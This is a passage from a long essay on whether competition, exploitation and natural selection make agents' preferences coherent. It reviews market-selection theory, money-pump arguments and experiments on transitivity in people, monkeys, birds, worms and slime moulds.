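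A betting example shows how the two influences combine. Two traders with logarithmic utility bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Ann knows the coin is fair, but Bob thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance. If they are equally patient, then in equilibrium Bob's consumption relative to Ann's is multiplied by $0.6/0.5=1.2$ after heads and by $0.4/0.5=0.8$ after tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so Bob's share shrinks towards zero over time. Now suppose Bob discounts each following period by 2 per cent and Ann by 5 per cent. His relative consumption is then also multiplied by $0.98/0.95$ at every toss, so one head and one tail together multiply it by about 1.02. Bob eventually has almost everything, even though he is still wrong about the coin.

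Bad forecasters can also survive by taking risks. In De Long, Shleifer and colleagues' *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), some traders misjudge how much returns vary and take on too much risk. Risky assets pay more on average, so these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors, and they can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one. The result assumes that they don't affect prices. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2004), Kogan, Ross and colleagues object that a trader can move prices with hardly any money. In their example, a share will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, and it costs 0.5 when all traders are rational. A newcomer with negligible wealth then buys claims to nearly everything that will be available to consume if the dividend turns out close to zero. The other traders value consumption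 most in that case, so the claims become very expensive, and the price of the share relative to a safe bond falls to about 0.25.

Thus even a trader who has lost almost everything in the market can influence everyone else. In their more general 2009 analysis, Kogan and colleagues found that accurate forecasters always win if either total wealth or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly traders dislike bets that put a given proportion of their consumption at stake. Outside these cases, traders with worse forecasts can survive if risk aversion grows fast enough compared with the differences between traders' beliefs.

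However, none of these models includes an incoherent trader. Bob maximises expected utility with a wrong probability, and his preferences can satisfy all four axioms. A market that ruins him removes a coherent agent because he is mistaken about a coin. Even if the market selection hypothesis were true everywhere, it would show only that markets reward accurate beliefs and patience. It would take a further argument to show that they select for coherence.

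According to the 2004 paper, a trader who overrates the chance of a boom makes the same choices as one who knows the true chance but values money more in a boom. So competition that removes false beliefs will also remove some harmless tastes.

A market can also look rational even if its members aren't. In *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, Nau and McCardle (1991) treat the absence of arbitrage (sure profits for an outsider) as a property of the whole market. On their account, individuals appear to optimise deliberately because they have adapted to that market. Orderly prices are therefore not enough to show that each trader has orderly preferences.

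### Competition among exploiters

Someone who hears about money pumps may reply that she would notice after a round or two and stop trading. A common answer is that this protects her from only one trader. Once others know that she is vulnerable, they will exploit her too, and the more exploiters there are, the faster she will lose her money.

However, a theorem in economics shows that in a competitive market, would-be exploiters undercut each other, which protects the victim. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) illustrates this with apples. If you believe that eating an apple will save your life, you would pay 10 million dollars for one, but the mistake costs you nothing because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. The mistake will cost you a great deal if you believe that only one farmer's apples will save you, and he knows it.

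He then works through a money pump. A consumer will have 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. On each day she gives full weight to that day's consumption and half weight to each later day:

$$U_1=\ln c_1+\tfrac12(\ln c_2+\ln c_3), \qquad U_2=\ln c_2+\tfrac12\ln c_3$$

Today she cares equally about tomorrow and the day after. Tomorrow she will care twice as much about that day as about the next, and she doesn't foresee the change. Her preferences on any one day are coherent, but they conflict with those she had the day before. Traders can exploit the conflict by selling her a more even split of the last two days and then, a day later, selling her the uneven one back:

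| | One trader at a time | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

When only one trader at a time makes the agent offers, he makes each offer just good enough for her to accept. She ends up with less on every day than she started with, and the traders keep about a third of a unit in total. If several traders compete for her business, they offer her better terms until no profit remains. She still trades in a circle, but she loses nothing by doing so.

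*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she began with (a money pump), whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The theorem assumes that her preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of today's consumption doesn't depend on what she consumed yesterday. Without that assumption, according to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a consumer whose tastes change is in general open to a money pump unless her preferences meet a different consistency condition. It also matters that trading is free. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that money pumps become plausible when trades have costs and people mispredict their own behaviour.

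The theorem and the warning about queues of exploiters are compatible because they describe different ways for traders to meet the consumer. In Laibson's monopoly case, there can be a new trader every day, and the consumer loses because each one deals with her alone and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ten traders who approach her one after another will take more than one trader would, but they will take almost nothing if they all offer her prices at the same time.

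Competition between exploiters lowers the loss $L$, which counts against the claim that adversaries make agents coherent. In the theorem's idealised market, $L$ falls to zero. The consumer then loses none of her endowment through her conflicting preferences, so this kind of exploitation gives her no reason to change them and puts her at no disadvantage against consistent neighbours. The closer a market is to this ideal, the less it selects against the incoherence that money pumps exploit. Agents outside markets lack this protection, since predators don't compete for prey by offering it better terms.

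Competition doesn't protect people from every bad outcome. In Laibson's example, a consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades her way to 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, so nobody has pumped her. But by her preferences on any of the three days, she is worse off than if she had never traded.

Hidden fees also survive competition. Suppose a bank account costs 100 dollars a year to provide, and half the customers don't foresee 90 dollars in extra charges, while the rest avoid them with 20 dollars' worth of effort. Competing banks will sell the account for 55 dollars and recover the other 45, on average, from the charges. Careless customers pay 145 dollars in all, while for careful ones the price and effort total 75. An honest bank that charges 100 dollars and explains its rivals' hidden charges attracts nobody, which Laibson calls the curse of education.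 A customer who understands the explanation does better by staying with his current bank and avoiding the charges.

Careless customers fail to foresee fees, which isn't incoherence in the sense of the four axioms, but the example shows how selection could continue in a competitive market. The banks make no profit, and the fees they collect from careless customers fund a cheaper account for careful ones, who end each year 70 dollars ahead. If a similar scheme could exploit incoherent preferences, coherent agents would grow richer relative to incoherent ones even if no firm made a profit.

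### Threats that haven't happened yet

Omohundro contrasted evolution with a self-improving system that can remove a weakness before anyone has exploited it. Some recent work suggests that evolution is less short-sighted than this contrast implies.

The 2026 essay *Fruit of Preterition* argues that noisy selection can favour long-term strategies over ones that do better at first. In its main example, a tribe can live in the Gardens, where its numbers grow tenfold in 99 per cent of generations and fall to zero in the rest, or on the Heath, where they always grow by a tenth. Expected growth is higher in the Gardens, and for many generations the tribes there will be far more numerous. But a Gardens tribe has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations, and less than 1 per cent of lasting 500. In the long run only the Heath tribes remain. A mutation that makes Heath-dwellers prefer the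 Gardens will eventually kill their descendants, so selection can favour lineages that give up something to prevent such mutations.

The essay also gives a rough condition for this to happen. Suppose that a safeguard costs an individual $s$ and eventually improves its lineage's fitness by $\delta$. The safeguard can spread if

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\le N\le\frac{1}{s}$$

The population must be large enough for selection to act on the benefit, but small enough for chance to outweigh selection against the disadvantage. If the benefit is 0.001 and the disadvantage is 0.00001, the population must be between 1,000 and 100,000. The essay calls this derivation very heuristic and acknowledges that dramatic cases seem uncommon in biology.

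Disaster has struck the Gardens about once in every hundred generations, killing the other tribes and leaving only the Heath tribes. To an outsider, the Heath tribes seem to have foreseen the disaster, but if it had never struck, nearly everyone would live in the Gardens. This kind of selection responds to rare threats over long periods, so it helps against an adversary who returns every few centuries but not against one who has never come.

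Organisms can also evolve to adapt faster, an ability biologists call evolvability. The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a reversible switch between the two states. These bacteria had become better prepared for change, but it was a change their ancestors had already gone through many times.

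Computer simulations give mixed results. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* found that certain patterns of change made populations of self-replicating programs better at adapting. In another set of simulations, *The variability of evolvability* found that the selection regime alone was not enough to predict whether evolvability would increase. Rare changes seem to be especially hard to prepare for. *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells* describes simulated cells whose environment changed every 1,000 generations. Over 14,000 generations, 52 per cent of the populations in one environment and 75 per cent in another failed at least once to readapt in time. A population that had just failed had a 55 per cent chance of coping with the next change, compared with 93 per cent for one that had just succeeded.

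Evolvability helps a lineage recover after a new adversary appears, provided that enough members survive the first encounter. It doesn't identify circular preferences as dangerous while they are still harmless, which Omohundro expects a self-improving system to do. *Fruit of Preterition* suggests a reason for lineages to keep some incoherence. Competition between parts of an organism can slightly harm the whole, and where the harm is too small for selection to act on, the competition persists and supplies variety from which later adaptations can arise. On this view, more selection doesn't always produce more coherence, though the essay claims only that such effects are possible in principle.

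Natural selection can still protect indirectly against a weakness that has never been exploited, by producing animals that can imagine a loss before they suffer it. A person who has never met a swindler can hear how a swindle works and decide not to fall for it. Her children will inherit her ability to think ahead but not her knowledge of the swindle, so she will have to tell them about it.

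## How coherent are humans and other animals, and did adversaries make them so?

Omohundro claims that exploitation by competitors helped make humans and other animals partly coherent. Researchers have measured coherence many times, by offering people and animals choices between gambles, foods or mates, and by studying supermarket records. Few have tested directly whether adversaries produced it, so we have to judge whether adversaries explain the measurements better than other causes do.

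### Do people's preferences run in circles?

The best-known evidence of circular preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In a later version with updated prizes, the first gamble offers a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, the second an 8 in 24 chance of $26.60, and so on to the fifth, which offers an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer each gamble to the next because its prize is larger. But the difference between 7 and 11 chances in 24 is too large to ignore. The fifth gamble is worth $10.27 on average and the first only $8.17, so the same person may well prefer the fifth to the first, which makes their preferences circular.

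Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to circular preferences. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. People often choose differently when shown the same pair again, so Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. He concluded that, by this measure, people could have circular preferences.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object to the measure. They imagine a professor who meets her student at one of three places, A, B or C, and prefers whichever is closer to where she is teaching that day. She ranks them ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over the week she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, although her ranking on any given day is consistent.

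Even if a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the next, her choices must obey a rule. If $P_{AB}$ is the probability that she chooses A over B, then

$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1$$

For the professor, the left side is $2/3+2/3-1/3=1$, which just satisfies the rule. A colleague might choose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. Her total is 1.1, which breaks the rule. Her majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings could produce her percentages.

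When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight participants broke the rule by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. One student broke the rule significantly in two of the three sets, and no one else did in any set. That makes two significant results in 54 tests, when chance alone would produce about three at the 5 per cent level. The test also caught 77 per cent of the simulated violators they tried it on, so it wasn't too weak to find violations.

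*Risky decision making* reports that other attempts to reproduce Tversky's pattern have also failed, though the debate continues. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reanalyzed six replications using a model of how people compare lotteries that allows either transitive or intransitive preferences.

The reanalysis supports the claim that people's preferences are transitive more than the claim that they are safe from money pumps. Suppose someone's ranking drifts between ABC, BCA and CAB for no particular reason. If she holds C while her ranking is ABC, she will pay to swap it for A. When her ranking becomes BCA she will pay to swap A for B, and when it becomes CAB she will pay to get C back. She has then paid three times to end up with what she had at the start, although her preferences were transitive at every moment. But to exploit her, a trader has to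 notice each change and offer the right swap before her ranking changes again.

### Budgets and shopping baskets

Economists can also test coherence by looking at how people spend a budget when prices change. Suppose meat costs $4 a kilo and vegetables $2 one month, and the prices swap the next. A shopper buys 6 kilos of meat and 3 of vegetables in the first month, then 3 of meat and 6 of vegetables in the second. She spends $30 each month, though the other month's basket would have cost only $24. If she always prefers more food to less, no single utility function can account for both purchases. Her choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which also forbids contradictions that arise through a longer chain of baskets.

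If the two sets of prices keep alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it costs $24 and sell it to her when she pays $30 for it. He would make $12 on the $60 she spends, or 20 per cent. Echenique, Lee and Shum call this percentage the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. They calculated it for 494 households that bought food at four grocery stores in an American city between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 broke the rule at least once, but a trader could typically have extracted about 6 per cent of their food spending, or $12.80 a month for an average household.

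Even that may be an overestimate. The researchers knew the shelf prices but often didn't know which coupons a household could have used, and they found that the resulting errors in prices could explain all the violations. It is also hard to choose a benchmark for the number of violators. When the researchers simulated households that shopped at random, only three or four out of 494 broke the rule, far fewer than in the real data.

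Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character". A real trader would have to know what each household was going to buy, keep eggs and ice cream for weeks until prices changed, and persuade people to buy from him instead of the supermarket, all for less than $13 a month. Most of these households had a weakness that a trader could exploit in principle, but it could persist because no trader could make a living from exploiting it.

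People are also partly coherent in experiments. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates, knowing that chance would decide which account paid out. The researchers scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction in that person's choices. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, and the shopper with the meat and vegetables would score 0.8. The average was 0.881. According to a 2011 version of the paper, 45 per cent of participants scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency.

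These scores measure less than full coherence. Participants had to choose every time, so the experiment couldn't reveal gaps in their preferences. A person who always put all her points in the same account would get a perfect score, although she would often be turning down a better chance of more money. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the test to catch such choices, the average score fell to 0.733. The test also doesn't require independence, the axiom that people break in Allais's example.

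If coherence is a general skill, people who have it in one setting should have it in others. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 decisions like those in the Dutch experiment, and the researchers compared the results with two years of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases. The average consistency score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the experiment did not predict their scores in the supermarket.

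Part of the reason could be that supermarket scores are noisy, as the correlations between a customer's scores in different periods were only 0.11 to 0.19. But some methods that made the supermarket scores more stable still left them unrelated to the experimental ones. In a separate experiment, scores for gambles, gifts to strangers and food choices correlated with each other at 0.25 to 0.41. People seem to be coherent about particular things in particular settings. We would expect this if adversaries punish incoherence only in the things they trade, but also if people get better at whatever they practise.

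### Jays, monkeys, worms and slime moulds

Animals can't describe their preferences, so researchers infer them from repeated choices. Thomas Waite (2001) gave grey jays a choice between one raisin a short way down a tube and larger numbers of raisins further in. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to his data, four of the 12 birds broke the rule by a significant margin. Four or more birds would do so by chance in only about one in 450 experiments of this size. This is stronger evidence of circular preferences than Tversky's experiment, although a bird that was indifferent between some options, or had no preference, could also fail the test.

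More often, animals change their preference between two options when a third appears. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2002) found this in hummingbirds feeding at artificial flowers. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a reversal in a tiny worm. When the third option was a neutral liquid, about twice as many worms went to one odour as to another. When the researchers replaced the liquid with a third odour, that ratio roughly reversed, and only about 10 per cent of the worms chose the new odour. An agent like this has no single scale of value, because its preference between two options depends on what else is available.

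Slime moulds are single cells with no brain. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) offered them foods that varied in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. The moulds' choices between pairs were transitive, but adding a worse option made them more likely to choose one of the others. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male fruit flies also chose transitively. The males ranked a diverse set of female lines in a consistent order, and following this order gave them more offspring.

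In the animal experiment that most resembles a human market, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos (2006) taught a small group of capuchin monkeys to buy food with metal tokens. When one food became cheaper, the monkeys bought more of it, as a consistent shopper would. But their choices also depended on how a deal was presented. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, while another showed two pieces and sometimes took one away. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys chose the first experimenter about 70 per cent of the time. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a 2025 study of another bias in capuchins, found large differences between individuals.

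Some of these violations may reflect changes in the animal rather than incoherence. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) explains that the best choice depends on the animal's condition as well as on the options. A starling that spends a day with an extra, poor source of food may end up hungrier, and a hungrier bird may sensibly choose differently. In the paper's experiments, adding a poor option changed the starlings' choices only when it also changed their condition.

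### When circular choices find more food

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can even choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because it is finding food as fast as possible. Its choices take into account that an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon come back. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* illustrates this with fruits that take different amounts of time to eat. A small model with invented numbers shows how it works.

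Suppose that an orange gives an animal 2 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, a banana gives 3 units and takes 2 minutes, and an apple gives 5 units and takes 4 minutes. In places with bananas, there is always one within reach. Oranges and apples are rarer. Where they occur, each has a 10 per cent chance of being there in any minute when the animal is free to eat, and it disappears if the animal doesn't take it. When there is nothing to eat, the animal waits a minute. The table compares what happens in places with only two kinds of fruit:

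| Fruits in the area | Best choice when both are there | Energy per minute | Energy per minute with the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange and banana | Orange | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Banana and apple | Banana | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Orange and apple | Apple | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The animal should take an orange over a banana, a banana over an apple, and an apple over an orange. When bananas are always available, it can get 1.5 units a minute by eating them. In the four minutes it takes to eat an apple, it could therefore get 6 units from bananas, while the apple gives only 5. Without bananas, it would probably spend most of the next few minutes waiting, so it may as well spend them eating the apple, which is the bigger fruit.

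A trader could exploit this circle only by deceiving the animal about which fruits were coming. The animal's choices ran in a circle only because each pair of fruits led it to expect different food afterwards. Its preferences are coherent once that future food is included in the description of its options. If all three fruits are available in the same place, the animal does best by ranking orange above banana above apple, and the circle disappears.

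Starlings follow a rule that works in nature but fails in a laboratory. In experiments described in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), starlings came to prefer an option that was less likely to give them food if it signalled immediately whether food was coming. They couldn't use the information, so they only lost food. In nature, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase and look for something else. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) argue in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that selection acts on a rule's overall reproductive success, so a rule that does well overall may still produce some bad decisions.

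Selection can also favour violations of independence. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* describes a population in which each individual makes a single choice, possibly at random, that affects how many offspring it has. Suppose that birds nesting in a valley raise three young in a dry year and none in a wet one, that birds on a hill do the reverse, and that three years in four are dry. A bird averages 2.25 young a year in the valley and 0.75 on the hill. But a lineage that nests only in the valley dies out in the first wet year. A large lineage grows fastest in the long run, by a factor of about 1.7 a year, if each member nests in the valley with a probability of three quarters. A bird that prefers this lottery to both the valley and the hill violates the independence axiom, which rules out strictly preferring a mixture of two options to each of them.

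In the model in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, selection for persistence produces decision-makers who give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant, so their choices don't fit the expected utility formula. For example, herders who keep only goats may earn more in the short term, but those who also keep camels are more likely to still have a herd in the long run.

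All these cases count against the idea that more selection always means more coherence by the four axioms. But they don't show that real incoherence is harmless, because the fruit-eater is coherent once one describes its options properly, and the birds' lineage follows a consistent policy even if its members seem not to. An observer who labels the options only as "orange" and "apple", or "valley" and "hill", will see incoherence in an animal that is doing very well.

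### Waste, practice and pumping

Where animals are coherent, the waste that incoherence causes may be enough to explain it. A male fly with circular preferences would spend time moving between females and leave fewer offspring, even if no other fly benefited. The fruit fly experiment shows that males benefit directly from ranking females consistently, but it gives no evidence of an adversary that punishes males that don't.

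A simple animal may not need selection to remove circular preferences. The random reflexes in *Agency and Coherence* mostly contained circles, but suppose instead that an animal's nervous system turns each option into a signal of some strength, and that the animal goes for the strongest. Strengths are numbers, which can't be ordered in a circle, so the animal's choices will be transitive from the start. Selection might still have to adjust the signals so that the animal wants things that are good for it.

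The psychologist Keith Stanovich (2013) argued that other animals often satisfy the axioms better than people do because the axioms are easier to follow with a simpler mind. People take more of the context into account when they choose. They care about what a choice symbolises, for example when they vote even though one vote will hardly change the result. They also have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. Each of these gives people more opportunities to contradict themselves.

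This comparison is hard to explain if adversaries were the main cause of coherence. Humans trade, bargain and cheat one another more than any other species, so they should have faced the most money pumps and become the most coherent. Yet if Stanovich is right, they are often less coherent than animals that have never traded. Adversaries may still have made people more coherent than they would otherwise be, but this would be hard to test.

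People can also become more coherent by learning. The economist John List (2003) tested this at a sports memorabilia show. He gave each visitor one of two collectable items at random and offered to exchange it for the other. About half the visitors should have received the one they liked less and wanted to swap. Among ordinary collectors with little trading experience, only 7 per cent swapped. Among experienced collectors, 47 per cent did, about the same as among professional dealers. The experienced collectors might have been more willing to trade to begin with, but in a later experiment List (2011) gave some people trading experience at random and found that it made them less reluctant to swap.

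List's result doesn't show that adversaries make people rational, though it is often taken as evidence that markets do. People who cling to what they have are hard to exploit with a money pump, because the pump requires them to keep swapping. They lose out by missing trades that would have suited them. List's collectors could have learned from experience that trading was worthwhile without anyone exploiting their reluctance to trade.

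Other experimenters have played the adversary themselves. Many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. Suppose someone prices the risky gamble at $5 and the safe one at $4, but would rather have the safe one. An experimenter can sell her the risky gamble for $5, exchange it for the safe one, and buy that back for $4. She is then a dollar poorer and has no gamble. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) did this to people repeatedly, and the inconsistency largely disappeared after a few rounds. In an earlier experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985), such trades made the inconsistencies smaller in dollar terms but didn't clearly make them rarer.

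These experiments provide the most direct support for the claim that adversaries can make people more coherent. The participants could see what they had lost, and the experimenter kept coming back until they learned. Few people meet such a persistent trader outside the laboratory, and a lifetime of ordinary experience doesn't seem to have the same effect. In the Dutch study, older participants scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger ones. Mental decline or less schooling may explain the difference, but the result provides no evidence that decades of dealing with adversaries make people more consistent.

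### What adversaries in nature exploit

Many adversaries in nature succeed by sending false signals. A common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and the egg often looks like the warbler's own. The cuckoo chick throws out the other eggs, then begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood. Some orchids look and smell like female bees or wasps, and males that try to mate with the flowers carry their pollen away.

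The warbler's preferences may be perfectly coherent. Like the bird that attacked the bumper, it mistakes one thing for another, or at least responds to a usually reliable cue.

Selection by cuckoos should therefore make warblers better at recognising impostors, and many host species do throw out eggs that look wrong. Cuckoos whose eggs are better copies then have an advantage, and the two species can go on adapting to each other for a long time. But the warbler doesn't need a more orderly ranking of its options, because the cuckoo exploits its mistakes about which eggs and chicks are its own.

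Few animals exchange goods, so money pumps are much rarer in nature than deception or predation.

Adversaries could more plausibly exploit preferences that depend on which other options are available. If hummingbirds visit a flower more often when a worse one is nearby, a plant could gain by growing next to one with worse flowers. This weakness does lie in the structure of the bird's preferences. But such plants would make hummingbirds more coherent only if the birds lost enough food to raise fewer young, which the hummingbird experiments didn't measure.

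### Does incoherence cost people anything?

In 2016 Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig looked for evidence that people who break coherence rules such as transitivity are poorer, less healthy or less happy than others, and found very little. They concluded that coherence shouldn't be a universal standard of rationality, and that it is often more useful to ask how well a way of deciding works in a particular environment.

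The Dutch study is the best evidence on the other side, and its main result was already in the 2011 version. Choi and colleagues compared households' wealth with the scores of the people who managed their finances. Among households with similar income, education and family structure, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The association remained when the researchers controlled for past income, and also when they added measures of risk attitudes and conscientiousness.

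The difference is large, but it doesn't show that incoherence made anyone poor. Wealthier people may have had more practice with financial choices, or some other ability may improve both their finances and their scores. Chen and colleagues found no link between people's coherence in the laboratory and in the supermarket, which makes it harder to treat a laboratory score as a measure of how well someone decides in general.

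Even if incoherence reduces people's wealth, adversaries need not be responsible. The 2011 version of the Dutch study found that people with higher scores were more likely to own their homes, and the Dutch tax system favours home owners. Someone who rents because he never worked this out has missed an opportunity without any trader exploiting him. Detecting adversaries would take different data, such as records showing that sellers identify inconsistent customers and earn more from them.

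The evidence therefore supports Omohundro's description of people and animals better than his explanation. Most of the preferences that researchers have tested are transitive or nearly so, while context effects and violations of independence are common. Pressure to avoid waste, together with learning, can account for much of this coherence, and simple nervous systems may produce some of it without any selection for coherence. Repeated money pumping can also teach people to be more consistent, at least in a laboratory. It remains a conjecture that adversaries made whole species more consistent over evolutionary time. A good test would compare animals whose rivals profit from their inconsistent choices with related animals that have no such rivals.

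## Which axioms must an agent satisfy to resist exploitation?

Suppose an adversary knows an agent's preferences exactly, spends nothing on searching, can offer any trade, and has no rivals to undercut him. If he ruined every agent with exploitable preferences, which agents would remain? Omohundro thought that only expected utility maximisers were safe. But if other kinds of agent would also survive, we can't expect weaker adversaries to remove them.

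The expected utility theorem doesn't support Omohundro's view. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* examines the other theorems that writers on AI cite for it. Leonard Savage's theorem, like the expected utility theorem, has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the view. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. The theorem shows that any undominated policy must maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

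A reader replied with a short theorem. If an agent has a price for every swap between two states of the world, and no series of swaps can return it to its starting point poorer, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof, but it rules out only cycles, and expected utility theory requires much more. As the reader acknowledged, the theorem also assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap has no gaps in its preferences. The remaining arguments are the money pumps for the individual axioms.

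### Transitivity

The coffee drinker with circular preferences lost 3 units because she treated each offer as if it were the last. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and works backwards. If she held B at the third offer, she would swap it for A. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave her with A, and she would rather keep C. So she accepts C at the first offer and makes no further trades. She has paid 1 unit for a cup she prefers to the one she had, which is no loss by her own preferences.

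In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works even on someone with this foresight. The trader in his pump keeps coming back even when the drinker refuses an offer. Suppose she starts with A, and he will visit three times, each time offering her the cup she prefers to the one she is holding, for 1 unit.

- On the last visit she will accept, since nothing comes after it.
- On the second visit, if she still holds A, refusing means ending up with C, and accepting means ending up with B. She prefers B to C, so she will accept. The same reasoning applies to the other cups.
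- On the first visit, refusing means ending up with B after two swaps, and accepting means ending up with A after three. She prefers A to B, so she accepts.

She ends up with the cup she started with and 97 units, although she foresaw every step.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a simpler pump, in which she pays before any cup has changed hands. She again holds A. The trader first offers to go away for 1 unit. If she refuses, he will offer to swap B for A for free, and if she refuses that, he will offer to swap C for A, also for free. She knows she would accept the last offer, so she would accept B to avoid ending up with C. But she prefers A to B by more than a unit, so she pays him to go away. She now has A and 99 units, when she could have kept A and all 100 by refusing all three offers.

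Resolute choice can protect her from this trader, though foresight alone can't. If she can decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then keep to that decision, she loses nothing. This means turning down C when he offers it, even though she would take it if it were the only offer she would ever get. Gustafsson doesn't think a rational agent would do this, because by then she has no reason to stick to a plan she no longer likes. But to predict which agents survive, we only need to know whether they can keep to their plans. A designer could write a program that never pays for what it can keep for free, and it could have circular preferences about coffee forever without losing money to this trader.

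Even a perfect adversary therefore can't remove all circular preferences. He removes agents that have them and also reconsider at every step.

### Independence

The people in Allais's example violate independence, and a trader who controls when they learn the result of the draw can exploit them. Suppose a woman prefers a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 of 100 tickets to one that pays $2,400 on 34, but would take a certain $2,400 over a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500 if she knew that the winning ticket was one of those 34.

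She starts with the 2,400-dollar lottery and pays the trader a dollar to exchange it for the other one. He then reveals whether the winning ticket is among the 34. If it isn't, she wins nothing and has lost her dollar. If it is, she pays him another dollar to swap her gamble for a certain 2,400 dollars. Whichever ticket wins, she ends up poorer than if she had kept her first lottery.

She could avoid this loss by foreseeing that she would swap back. But the trader can again charge her in advance. This time she holds the 2,500-dollar lottery, and he announces that he will offer her the certain money if the winning ticket is among the 34. She knows she would accept, which would in effect turn her lottery into the one she likes less. So she pays him a dollar to cancel the offer, although she could have declined it later for free.

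This pump assumes that once she learns the winning ticket is among the 34, she chooses as if the other 66 had never existed. Decision theorists call this assumption separability, and she may reject it. When she chose the gamble, she already faced a 66 per cent chance of winning nothing, and she planned for the case that has now occurred. If she sticks to the gamble for that reason, the trader gets nothing from her.

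The birds that did best by nesting in the valley with probability three quarters and on the hill otherwise also depend on this kind of resoluteness. A bird that prefers the lottery to either place will want to draw again as soon as it learns the result. If it had to give up some resources for each new draw, it could keep drawing until it had none left. A bird that acts on its first draw gives up nothing and has the same chance of nesting in each place.

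### Completeness

The woman from the earlier example can't decide between nursing and carpentry, and remains undecided when the carpenter's wage goes up by ten pounds a year. She prefers carpentry with the raise to carpentry without it, but has no preference between nursing and either of them. If she has the carpentry job with the raise, she may swap it for nursing, and then swap nursing for carpentry without the raise. She has then given up ten pounds a year for nothing. Gustafsson discusses this money pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997.

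Her preferences allow both swaps but don't require either, so she might toss a coin each time someone makes her an offer. A trader could keep offering her the other job while lowering both wages in ten-pound steps. On average she would accept half the offers and lose ten pounds a year with every second acceptance, so after a hundred offers she would be about 250 pounds a year worse off. A perfect adversary would therefore ruin an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences with coin tosses and remembers nothing.

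Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. When she swaps A for B, she turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so she refuses it and stays a nurse. The rule prevents her from ending up with a worse version of a job she could have had, but it doesn't tell her which job is better.

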